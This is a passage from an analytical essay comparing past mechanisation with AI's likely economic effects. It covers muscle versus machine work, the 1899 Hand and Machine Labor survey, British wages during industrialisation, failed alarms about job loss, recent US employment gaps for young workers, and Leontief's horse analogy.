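Farming changed much later. Steenwyk and colleagues estimated how much physical work people, animals and machines did on the world's farms from 1800 to 2012. For people and animals, they multiplied typical power by hours worked. For machines, they multiplied the fuel or electricity that farms used by the efficiency of tractors and electric motors. There are no direct figures for farm fuel before 1961, so they inferred earlier use from the number of tractors. The machines' share in the early decades is therefore approximate.

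On these estimates, muscle did 97 per cent of the work in 1920, about 80 per cent in 1950 and under 20 per cent by 2012. American factories had already been running on engines for generations by 1950. If machine work grew at a steady rate after 1950, machines overtook muscle in useful work sometime in the 1970s.

Machines overtook people and animals in energy consumed later still. Steenwyk and colleagues count everything that a farm worker or draft animal eats, including on days off, and by that measure muscle now turns roughly 5 per cent of its energy into work, against about 30 per cent for a tractor. At those rates, machines consume more energy than people and animals only once they do more than six-sevenths of the work. World farming had only about reached that share by 2012. Counting only the food burned during working hours would roughly triple the efficiency of muscle and make the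 crossover date earlier.

| Measure | Setting | Evidence | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed power | US factories | Engines had 11 times the workers' own power in 1869 | Well before 1869 |
| Output | US manufacturing | 94% came from plants using power in 1904 | Before 1904 |
| Share of tasks | The most modern US factories | 48% of operations used power in the 1890s | About 1900, and later in ordinary factories |
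| Useful work | World farms | Machines did 20% in 1950 and over 80% in 2012 | Probably the 1970s |
| Energy consumed | World farms | Muscle needs about six times as much energy for the same work | About 2012 or later |

The farm figures also show two ways machines can gain a larger share of the work. Between 1920 and 1950 they mostly took over work that people and animals had done, and the total hardly changed. After 1950 they mostly added new work. Work per hectare rose from about 500 megajoules a year to 2,400, while the muscle work in that total has fallen by only about a third since engines arrived. Much of the new work was pumping, most of which nobody had ever done by hand. Farmers who had let gravity bring water to their fields, or had gone without, began to irrigate with electric pumps.

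### The claim that machines do 99.9 per cent of physical work

Sequoia Capital claims, without giving a source, that physical work went from 99 per cent biological to 99.9 per cent machine. Its essay defines physical work as force times distance, which is useful work in the form of motion. But a few lines later, the essay calls human muscle a rounding error in the "global energy budget", which is a different quantity.

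The starting figure is plausible for some places but too high for others. If muscle still did 97 per cent of the work on the world's farms in 1920, it may well have done 99 per cent in 1800. But in the United States, sources other than muscle already supplied up to a fifth of the energy for physical work by 1850.

*A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the other end. It tracks the world's energy through three stages from 1971 to 2020. Primary energy is what people take from nature, such as crude oil or a standing crop. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol in a tank or food on a plate. Useful energy is what does the job, such as turning a car's wheels or swinging a pick. Muscle's share of primary energy fell from 9.1 per cent in 1971 to 3.4 per cent in 2020, and its share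 of final energy fell from 5.6 to 2.4 per cent. Machines had therefore passed muscle on both measures long before 1971.

Muscle accounted for 2.4 per cent of final energy but only about 0.24 per cent of useful energy, leaving machines with nearly 99.8 per cent. Its useful share is smaller because bodies waste more of what they take in than machines do. People and animals turned an average of 6.5 per cent of their food and feed into work, while the average for all energy uses was 65 per cent in 2020.

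That is close to Sequoia's figure, but it is the wrong measure, because most useful energy heats or cools things, and people never used muscle to warm houses or smelt iron. Brockway and colleagues also weight each form of energy by how much work it could do in principle, which gives very little weight to warm air. With this weighting, muscle's share of the useful total in 2020 was about 0.65 per cent. That total still includes a lot of industrial heat. Propelling vehicles accounted for about 28 per cent of the total on average over the period, and if we compare muscle with vehicles alone, its share rises to 2.3 per cent. The true figure for all motion must lie between these two, because factory motors and pumps also move things. Machines therefore do about 98 or 99 per cent of the world's physical work in Sequoia's sense.

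These numbers are rough. Brockway and colleagues had to assume what fraction of workers do manual jobs (half of those in agriculture, for instance, and a quarter of those in industry). They also assumed that manual workers work at an average pace through every working hour, which probably overstates the total. But they counted only employed people, so they missed anyone carrying water home or walking to school.

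On one measure, installed power, 99.9 per cent looks about right. Another undated slide titled *Technology* puts the capacity of all American prime movers, including human bodies, at under 10 million horsepower in 1850 and over 35 billion more recently. It describes this as a 3,500-fold rise, or 350-fold per head, which implies a population of roughly 230 million. At 75 watts each, that many people would have about 23 million horsepower, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. But the total includes idle capacity, much of it presumably in parked cars.

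The premise still holds, because a machine share of 98 per cent is nearly all of the work. The difference between 98 and 99.9 matters only for fitting a curve to the numbers to estimate a date. For the comparison with thinking, it matters more that people still use their muscles. Muscle's share of useful energy fell by three-quarters between 1971 and 2020, mainly because machines did far more work. Brockway and colleagues' figures imply that the total amount of muscle work in the world fell by only about a tenth over the same period.

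### The Hand and Machine Labor survey

Daugherty and colleagues quote an engineer who said that US factory output grew 9.6-fold between 1869 and 1919 and that mechanical power was the most important factor. By Jerome's figures, factory horsepower grew about 14-fold over the same years and the number of factory workers fivefold, so each worker had about 2.8 times as much power and produced about 1.9 times as much. We can't tell from these totals how much of the extra output was due to the power, because factories also changed in many other ways.

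In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected what workers could produce. His staff chose 672 products and services, 626 of them manufactured goods, and defined each one precisely, such as fifty dozen triangular saw files, four inches long. For each product they found one establishment using the most modern machine methods and another using the old hand methods. They listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, the number of workers and the time taken, and then scaled the times to the same quantity of output for both methods.

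Making a dozen steel garden rakes, for example, took 16 operations in the machine plant, which employed six men. Cutting the iron to size with water-powered shears took 2 minutes and 24 seconds. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the plant took 24 minutes and involved no machinery.

The staff also noted which hand operations corresponded to which machine operations. Wright published the results in 1899 in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages, but said he regretted having no way to summarise them. Atack and colleagues digitised the survey and did the calculation he could not. They dropped every product whose hand method used any engine or water power, which left 551 products, and then compared 4,405 operations, or small groups of operations, that workers had done under both methods.

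On average, the machine plants needed 17.2 per cent of the labour time that hand producers needed to do the same thing, so each hour of work produced almost six times as much. The plants used steam or water power in about 55 per cent of the matched operations. (The 48 per cent figure given earlier is lower because it includes operations that existed only in the machine plants.)

Atack and colleagues then asked how much of the sixfold gain came from the power. Their method was to compare powered and unpowered operations within the same product. If powered machinery is what saves time, the plant that made rakes should have gained much more on cutting iron than on inspecting. Because savings multiply (halving a time twice leaves a quarter of it), they worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and let them divide the gain into shares. The model is

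change in log time = product effect + type-of-match effect + λ × powered,

where "powered" is 1 if the machine plant used steam or water power anywhere in the operation and 0 if it did not. The product effect captures whatever made a whole plant faster at all of its operations. The type-of-match effect allows for cases in which the factory had split or merged the old hand operations. The remaining term, λ, is the extra saving from power.

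The estimate of λ is −1.037, which means that power cut the time for an operation by a further 65 per cent. This effect applied to only 55.2 per cent of operations, so power contributed 1.037 × 0.552, or 0.572, to the average change in log time. The total average change was 1.761, so power accounts for 32.5 per cent of the gain.

This estimate could be too high. Factory owners presumably bought machines first for the operations where they expected to save the most time, and some of those operations might have sped up a lot anyway. Atack and colleagues therefore needed something that made an operation more likely to use power but had no other effect on its speed. They took the verbs from Wright's descriptions of the hand operations and gave only the list to a colleague, an expert in the history of technology. Without looking at the survey, this colleague sorted the verbs by whether anyone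 in the world could have mechanised that activity by 1900, classing cutting, sewing and stitching as mechanisable and overseeing, finishing and marking as not. Using only the variation in power use that this sorting predicts, Atack and colleagues got a λ of −0.749 and a share of 23.5 per cent. The margin of error includes the first estimate, so the data do not establish that the first one was too high, and a quarter to a third is a fair summary of the share.

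The total gain was 5.8-fold. Powered machinery contributed a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, and everything else a factor of 3.3 to 3.9. The model implies that machine plants with no power but all their other advantages would still have needed only 26 to 30 per cent of the hand producers' time.

Wright himself had stressed another advantage, the division of labour, in which each worker did one small part of the job all day. Atack and colleagues found that measures of it accounted for about 16 per cent of the gain, and production in large batches for another 2 per cent or so. Shorter working days accounted for a little under 3 per cent, perhaps because workers were less tired. They caution that these are correlations, since they had no equivalent of the list of verbs for these factors. Nothing they could measure explains about a third of the gain.

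Wright's staff looked for the most modern plants rather than a representative sample of American manufacturing, so the sixfold gain is probably larger than the typical one. If all American manufacturing had switched from hand methods to these over the nineteenth century, output per worker would have grown by 1.8 per cent a year, whereas Atack and colleagues put the actual rate at about 1.5. They see no reason why the choice of plants should distort power's share of the gain, though a sample of this kind can't show whether they are right. The hand records were also about three decades older on average than the machine records, and one dated from 1813, so some of the difference is progress over time.

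The comparison also leaves out operations that only one method involved. Machine plants had 3,275 of these, such as supplying power and checking quality, while hand producers had 329. The new operations took more time than the abandoned ones, so machines saved less time on a finished product than on the matched operations alone. The times also exclude the labour of building the machines and mining the coal.

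The most serious problem with using the result for a forecast is that it probably understates what engines contributed. It covers only what power did directly, at the workbench, and leaves out the other changes that power made possible. A factory can divide its work into small steps only if it sells enough to keep each specialist busy, and Atack and colleagues think that better transport was critical in creating markets of that size. Much of that transport was by steam train. Without engines, factories would have lost some of their division of labour as well as their powered machines, so the full contribution of engines was probably more than a third, though the survey can't show how much more.

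### Useful work and American growth

Other researchers give energy a much larger role. *Accounting for Growth* (Ayres and Warr, 2002) starts from a finding of the 1950s that growth in capital, meaning buildings and equipment, explained only about an eighth of the historical growth in output per worker. Economists attributed most of the rest to "technical progress", a label for whatever their model left unexplained, which nobody could measure independently.

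Ayres and Warr suspected that part of what was missing was physical work. They wrote output as the product of three terms:

output = energy × (useful work ÷ energy) × (output ÷ useful work).

This is true by definition and explains nothing by itself, but it separates the energy an economy takes in from the work it gets out. American power stations, for example, needed a ninth as much fuel to generate a unit of electricity at the end of the twentieth century as at the beginning, and Americans used over 1,300 times as much electricity.

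They then tried to reproduce the growth of the American economy from 1900 to 1998 using labour, capital and one further input. With raw energy as the third input, the model fell well short of actual growth, so they still needed a large allowance for technical progress. With useful work instead, the model needed no such allowance to follow actual growth very closely until the mid-1970s. It then fell somewhat short, leaving about 12 per cent of the growth in the last quarter of the century unexplained. They suspected the gap was mainly due to information technology. Their total for useful work includes horses and mules, engines, electricity and heat, but omits human muscle, which they considered too small to matter.

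The fit is close, and it seems to contradict the evidence from the factories. Ayres and Warr discuss the two standard objections to reading it as proof that useful work caused the growth.

One problem is causation. Output and useful work both rose throughout the century, and any two series that do so will track each other fairly well. People who get richer buy cars, heat more rooms and take more flights, so growth also raises energy use. A third factor, such as better engineering, could also have driven both. Ayres and Warr accept that correlation can't settle this. They describe a loop in which cheaper power lowers prices, lower prices raise demand, and higher demand leads firms to install more power. The loop is plausible, but if it is right, causation runs in both directions and the fit does not show how much of the growth began with power.

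Useful work, the input Ayres and Warr measure, rises when people burn more fuel and also when engineers design better turbines. Better turbines are a form of technical progress, so the input already includes some of that progress. This is part of the reason Ayres and Warr need no separate allowance for it.

The other objection is that energy's small share of spending implies a small effect on output. In the standard theory, competitive firms buy each input until a little more of it is worth what it costs, so an input's share of total spending shows how much output responds to it. Labour received about 70 per cent of American income and capital received the rest, while spending on fuel and electricity came to only a few per cent of output. If energy's share were 5 per cent, doubling the energy supply would multiply output by 2^0.05, a rise of about 3.5 per cent, and even a thousandfold increase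 would raise output by only 41 per cent. Growth accounting, which relies on shares like these, has usually given steam a modest role in the Industrial Revolution.

Ayres and Warr reply that the theory assumes an economy that makes everything in a single step. In reality, power is used to make steel, steel to make machines, and machines to make consumer goods, and they argue that each stage can multiply the effect of the original input. This argument would need evidence on how large the multiplication is. They add that some inputs, such as a stable climate, have no price, and that it would be absurd to conclude that those contribute nothing. This is clearly right about unpriced inputs, but fuel has a price.

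A simpler reply is that a cost share measures what a little more of something is worth, given how much people already have, rather than what they would lose without it. Households spend very little on water but could not live without it. Energy may take a small share of spending because engines have made it abundant.

### A thousandfold rise in power

Over long periods, power has grown much faster than output. If the slide's figures are right, American capacity per head grew 350-fold from 1850. World output per head grew about 22-fold between 1850 and 2000 in the estimates that Muehlhauser used. The two series cover different populations, but that can't explain so wide a gap. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in farming. Steenwyk and colleagues found that farmers nearly tripled the food they got from each hectare between 1950 and 2012, but used about 4.5 times as much physical work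 to do it. Fertiliser also contributed to the larger harvests, so the extra work was not the only cause of the increase.

To see why, suppose a mason needs ten hours to make a stone lintel: five for sawing and lifting, and five for measuring, fitting and checking. A new engine then gives the workshop a thousand times as much power, which cuts the sawing and lifting to 18 seconds. The lintel now takes five hours and 18 seconds, so the mason can make almost twice as many in the same time. Another thousandfold increase in power would save less than 18 seconds per lintel.

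In general, if power speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (s/k + 1 − s).

With s at one half and k at 1,000, this comes to 1.998. The result never exceeds 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes. If sawing and lifting had taken nine of the ten hours, the limit would be ten.

The reason is that power and careful measurement are complements here, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. To get much beyond double the output, the mason has to speed up the measuring. If standard sizes and a specialist cut the measuring, fitting and checking to two and a half hours, output doubles again with no extra power. The factories in Wright's survey seem to have done something like this.

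The example also helps to reconcile Ayres and Warr with their critics. Before the engine arrived, sawing and lifting took half of the mason's time, so an improvement in them would have been worth a lot. Now they take about 0.1 per cent, and more power is worth almost nothing. But the business still depends on the power it has. If the engine broke down and the mason had no other way to lift stone, the business would produce no lintels.

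The formula leaves out new products. It assumes the workshop keeps making lintels, but people used cheap power to do things that no amount of muscle could have done, such as flying. Sequoia Capital emphasizes this, and it is a fair reason to think the limit in the example understates what engines eventually did for people. Even so, an airline needs pilots, airports and passengers with time to travel, which more powerful engines do not supply.

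For AI, this means the amount of thinking machines do is a poor guide to how much they will add to output. A thousandfold increase in thinking could double output or raise it a hundredfold, depending on how much of production can't be sped up by thinking.

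## What earlier automation did to jobs and wages

Cheap power made economies much richer, but a richer economy can still leave many workers with lower pay or no job. People who expect AI to leave workers employed usually argue from earlier automation:

1. Every earlier wave of machinery made people fear lasting mass unemployment.
2. Each time, enough new work appeared to employ the people whose work the machines took over.
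3. AI is another wave of the same kind.
4. Therefore enough new work will appear again.

The first premise is only roughly true. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, found that economists largely stopped worrying about machinery in the late nineteenth century, while industry was still mechanising. Even the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, began in Nottingham by complaining mostly about low wages and working practices. But the argument doesn't need this premise, because new work can appear whether or not anyone was afraid.

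Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, gives the simplest evidence for the second premise. If two centuries of new technology had steadily destroyed work, only a few people would still have jobs. This evidence rules out ever-rising unemployment as the effect of past machines, but not decades of poor pay or the ruin of whole trades, both of which happened in Britain.

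### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. When a machine takes over a task that people used to do (displacement), the share of income that goes to workers falls. That share rises when a new task appears that suits people better than machines (reinstatement). Automation also makes products cheaper, and if customers then buy more of them, employers need more people for the tasks machines still can't do.

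The English cotton trade shows how these effects can arrive decades apart. Making cloth involves spinning yarn and then weaving it. From the 1770s machines took over spinning, which displaced people who had spun at home. Yarn became cheaper, people bought more cloth, and the trade needed more weavers because weaving was still done by hand. Many of the spinners became weavers, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*

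About a generation later, power looms took over weaving too. One loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving at home. If each loom needed one attendant, cloth sales would have had to grow at least tenfold to keep the same number of people weaving. This time the displaced workers had no related task to move into, and the factories offered relatively few new jobs. Cotton handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, not adjusted for prices. Factory workers earned around 120 pence throughout, so even a weaver who got a job in a mill would have made about half of what handweaving paid in 1806.

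New kinds of work came mostly after 1850, when steam and electricity created jobs for engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators. Mokyr and colleagues note that the weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. They say handweaving's decline was largely over within one generation, which is quick for an economy but would have lasted the rest of a middle-aged weaver's working life.

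In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that machinery could "render the population redundant" and make workers poorer. He reasoned that employers pay wages out of a limited fund. If an employer with 1,000 pounds for wages spends 400 of it on a machine, only 600 is left for workers, even if profits are as high as before. Ricardo thought this case was fairly unusual, and that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour.

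People now draw opposite lessons from this episode. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson admire Ricardo for noticing what was happening to the weavers and revising his theory. Mokyr and colleagues cite him as a brilliant economist who was "terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour, and advise modern economists to be cautious about predicting the end of work. The first reading seems fairer to Ricardo, who limited his claim to certain cases and mostly to the short run.

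Reinstatement can also weaken. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to estimate how much each effect had changed the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. New work still appeared, but apparently more slowly, and the theory does not guarantee that it will keep up with displacement.

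### Wages in Britain from 1780 to 1900

British workers as a whole waited a long time for higher pay. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared standard estimates of output per worker and real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. The last row of the table compounds the two periods.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
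|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |
| 1780–1900 | 177% | 150% |

The worst period was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow at all. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. It was back to its old level around 1900, by which time wages had mostly caught up with output per worker.

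Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the new technology's need for a lot of capital. Demand for capital pushed the rate of profit from near 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the 1850s. Owners invested much of their profit in more equipment. By about 1850 there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without any of these, but that doesn't show they had no effect. If they caused much of the pause, it is a weaker precedent for AI.

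Historians also disagree about the size of the gap. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster than Allen's sources imply and output more slowly, so that workers gained more than owners did. Allen finds neither series convincing. ITIF (2020), a think tank on technology policy, cites newer estimates by Nicholas Crafts, in which wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. On those figures, pay grew slowly mainly because productivity did. That would be better news for workers if AI raises productivity quickly, since they would not have to wait for a gap as large as Allen's to close.

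In both accounts, wages grew by only about 12 per cent in fifty or sixty years, which is longer than most careers. Wages also don't measure working conditions. Mokyr and colleagues cite a review by the historian Joachim Voth, who concluded that workers had worked longer and harder, in more dangerous and unhealthy places, in exchange for their modest gains by 1850. The claim that new work appeared is therefore much weaker than the claim that workers were better off, and optimists need evidence for both.

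### Farmers and human computers

American farming is the largest case of an occupation shrinking while total employment grew. Its share of American workers fell from about three-quarters in 1800 to about 1 per cent now, an average decline of a little under 2 per cent a year. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so a decline that slow can happen mostly through farmers' children taking other jobs.

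The actual decline was less even. The economics blog Conversable Economist puts farming's share at 25 to 30 per cent in the early 1930s and 2 to 3 per cent in 1982, a fall of nearly 5 per cent a year. It expresses doubt that modern technology is more disruptive than that. This is a good answer to the claim that office workers face an unprecedented rate of change today, but AI could still displace people faster than tractors did.

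Human computers lost their occupation altogether. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living, often for astronomers, engineers or armies. During the Second World War, the US Army employed women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Each path took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the university's engineers completed in 1945, could calculate one in about 30 seconds, about 2,400 times as fast.

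By the 1970s hardly anyone still worked as a human computer. American civilian employment grew from about 59 million in 1950 to 79 million in 1970, but there were too few human computers for these totals to show much about how they fared. ENIAC created a new task, programming, because the machine could do the sums but people had to work out which sums to do and set it up to do them. Six of the women became its first programmers.

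### The failed alarms

Many people have predicted that work would run out. Five well-known or typical examples are in the table.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Thomas Mortimer, a writer on economics | Machines such as sawmills would shut thousands out of useful work | No large-scale unemployment from machinery during the Industrial Revolution |
| 1935 | Ewan Clague, a labour economist | Displacement would go on outpacing the creation of jobs | Very low unemployment by the mid-1940s |
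| 1964 | The "Triple Revolution" committee | Automated production would need less and less human labour | US unemployment fell from about 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent by 1969 |
| 1982 | Wassily Leontief, an economist | Labour would lose its place as the main input to production | US unemployment fell from over 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent or less several times in later decades |
| 1995 | A union leader whom the writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval | Within thirty years, 2 per cent of the world's workers might be enough to meet all demand | Most of the world's workers still had jobs in 2025 |

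In 1964, the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and others signed an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson asking the government to guarantee everyone an income. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would break the link between having a job and having an income, but in 1969 American employers were short of workers.

Mokyr and colleagues observe that fears about technology often appear when growth is weak. Clague wrote during the Depression, and Leontief published just before unemployment passed 10 per cent. Both probably mistook a temporary shortage of demand for a permanent shortage of work. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, made this criticism in 1939, arguing that unemployment then had little to do with machines. Weak growth doesn't explain the 1964 letter, which came during an expansion.

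Including Wiener's 1950 forecast, six of these alarms have failed. Laplace's rule then puts the present alarm's chance of being right at one in eight, which is low but far from negligible for an event of this size. The rule assumes that every alarm has the same chance of being right, although sawmills and modern AI differ enormously in what they can do.

The list also leaves out narrower warnings that came true, such as a handloom weaver's expectation that power looms would ruin the trade. Even Leontief was partly right, because income inequality did rise after 1982. The failed predictions show that people who understood the machines of their time still overestimated how much work those machines would eliminate, but not that people would stay employed if a machine could do most work.

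### Machines that can also do the new work

The argument's third premise is that AI is another wave of the same kind. Reinstatement protects workers only if new tasks appear and employers prefer people for them. Both conditions have held for two centuries, but the machines available could do very little. Mokyr and colleagues note that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, compare, read, hear or make quick decisions. They concede it is "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different.

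A simple example shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose that people do 100 kinds of task, and that each wave of automation takes a fifth of the tasks they have and creates 20 new ones. If people get all the new tasks, they still have 100 after five waves. If machines take half of the new ones, people are left with about 66, and if machines take them all, about 33. The machines displace people at the same rate in every case. (Having fewer kinds of task need not mean fewer jobs, since demand for the remaining ones could grow.)

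In physical work, machines already do many of the new tasks, such as most of the pumping that farms added after 1950. The new work that people got during industrialisation, such as engineering, accounting and supervising, depended more on thinking. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, argues that machines are now beginning to substitute for brains as well, leaving people with work that involves smiling and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do.

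The economist Anton Korinek makes the same objection about artificial general intelligence. He told Knowable Magazine that because it could perform any cognitive task, it might leave few economic roles that only people can fill. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) credit "the generality of human capability" with keeping people employed and raising real wages through earlier waves of automation in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. If they are right, employment and wages held up because of an advantage that AI developers are trying to remove. Programming gave some of the human computers new work, for example, but AI is improving at it. Its score on a set of software engineering tests rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, and AI has become much more capable since.

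Mokyr and colleagues give three answers. First, people have said "this time is different" before, as Rifkin did in 1995. Second, people are bad at imagining future jobs. Nineteenth-century economists could not have predicted online-reputation managers, and forecasts based on today's occupations miss the ones that don't exist yet. Third, under the principle of comparative advantage, people can still usefully specialise in what they do least badly, even if machines are better at everything.

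None of this fully answers the objection. The earlier predictions that failed were about less capable machines. New occupations will almost certainly appear, but machines may fill them, and an online-reputation manager does the kind of screen-based work that AI is most likely to take over. Comparative advantage gives people useful work but doesn't ensure that it pays a living wage. Mokyr and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they expect work to last but think governments may have to supplement some workers' wages and provide food, housing and health care.

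Kishtainy offers a better reason for confidence over the next few years, which is that much of the economy is physical. Software that can write a legal brief still can't cut hair or comfort a crying toddler. This protects people who do such work only as long as robots remain poor at it. Displaced office workers are less protected, because if many of them look for physical work at once, they may push down its pay.

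### American employment since 2022

The latest evidence shows little sign of mass displacement in the United States, but young office workers are having trouble getting hired. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported in 2025 that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have more detailed figures, from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent after November 2022, compared with 6 per cent for all workers in the sample.

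Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The details resemble displacement. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work. Young workers have also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice. In exposed occupations, employers are mainly hiring fewer young Americans, and base pay for these workers has changed little. The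 weavers, by contrast, kept working as their pay collapsed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. But they note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to high interest rates or a slump in the technology industry.

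*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by labour-market researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group named RAISE US, found a shortfall among office workers more generally. According to Irwin and Brown's description of the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The researchers think employers are hiring less rather than laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

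The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Its size also depends on assuming that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, which is consistent with the optimistic argument, but that total doesn't distinguish new kinds of work from more hiring in old occupations, so it can't show whether reinstatement is keeping up.

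## The fate of the working horse as a forecast for people

New tasks kept people employed through two centuries of automation, and kept horses employed for most of that time. In the first half of the twentieth century, engines took over nearly everything that working horses did, and farmers stopped breeding them. Wassily Leontief argued that computers could do to people what tractors had done to horses. Most economists reject the comparison, but the horse is the clearest case of machines eliminating work faster than new tasks replaced it, so its history is useful for working out what would have to happen for people to be displaced too.

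### Leontief's argument

Leontief made the comparison several times around 1980. The fullest version is his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) has reposted the chapter.

1. Engines replaced workers' muscles, but people had to guide the engines, so employers needed workers' minds more than before and paid more for them.
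2. Computers are now replacing minds, beginning with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones.
3. A machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.
4. Workers who lose their jobs in one industry will not necessarily find work in another, just as horses did not.
5. Lower wages can delay replacement but not prevent it, because machines keep improving while wages can fall only so far.
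6. Therefore people will become less important in production, as horses did.

The first premise explains why wages rose during earlier automation, so that rise does not refute Leontief. In the fourth, he claimed only that no economic law guarantees new work will appear, not that it never would. He made one exception to the second premise, for creative imagination, which he thought machines could not replace.

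Leontief illustrated the fifth premise with a farmer who feeds his horses fewer oats. The farmer could put off buying a tractor for a while, but tractors would keep improving and horses have to eat something. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979), which is based on testimony to Congress, argues that a large general wage cut would likewise delay the replacement of workers by machines only temporarily.

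The 1979 article also warns against the common use of output per worker as evidence that workers are doing well. Suppose a region harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with 100 horses, or 10 tonnes per horse. If tractors replace 90 of the horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 100 tonnes, and it keeps rising as more horses leave, even though horses are becoming less useful. Leontief made the same point about telephone operators, whose measured productivity rose as automatic switchboards replaced them. Output per worker can therefore rise whether workers are becoming more valuable or nearly unnecessary.

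Leontief's evidence that computers were replacing minds was thin. In an April 1983 newsletter article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he pointed to electronic banking and to word processors replacing secretaries. He expected unemployment to rise steadily, and it did not, but as with Wiener's forecast, that counts against his timing more than against his comparison of workers to horses.

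### Work that machines created for horses

For well over a century, new machines increased the demand for horses. England began building canals in earnest around 1750, and a horse towing a barge could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post by an economist who writes on the forum LessWrong as tim h, explains that canals made transport so much cheaper that people sent far more goods. Demand for horses in the country as a whole therefore held steady or grew, though some observers had concluded that transport would soon need far fewer of them. It is hard to tell whether the canal routes ended up with more horses.

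Railways competed with horses more directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. By 1833, the railway had reduced that to one. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railway companies also kept their own horses to move wagons where there was no track, according to Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution. Lowenstein adds that some people had expected even the bicycle to replace the horse.

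Steam did not replace horses on American farms. Engineers had built very powerful steam tractors by the 1870s, but the machines weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into all but the driest soil and sometimes exploded. In an encyclopedia article on the history of the tractor, the economic historian William White puts American production at under 2,000 a year in the 1890s. Farms gained much more horsepower in those years from additional horses than from steam tractors.

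The table combines several counts. Those for 1918 and later cover farms only.

| Year | Horses and mules in the United States | Change from the 1918 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | |
| 1900 | Over 21 million | |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | |
| 1945 | 11.6 million | −56% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −71% |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | −84% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −89% |

The later figures are from the farm census, as reported in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. Other accounts put the decline by 1960 at 85 to 88 per cent, depending on which animals they count and which year they start from.

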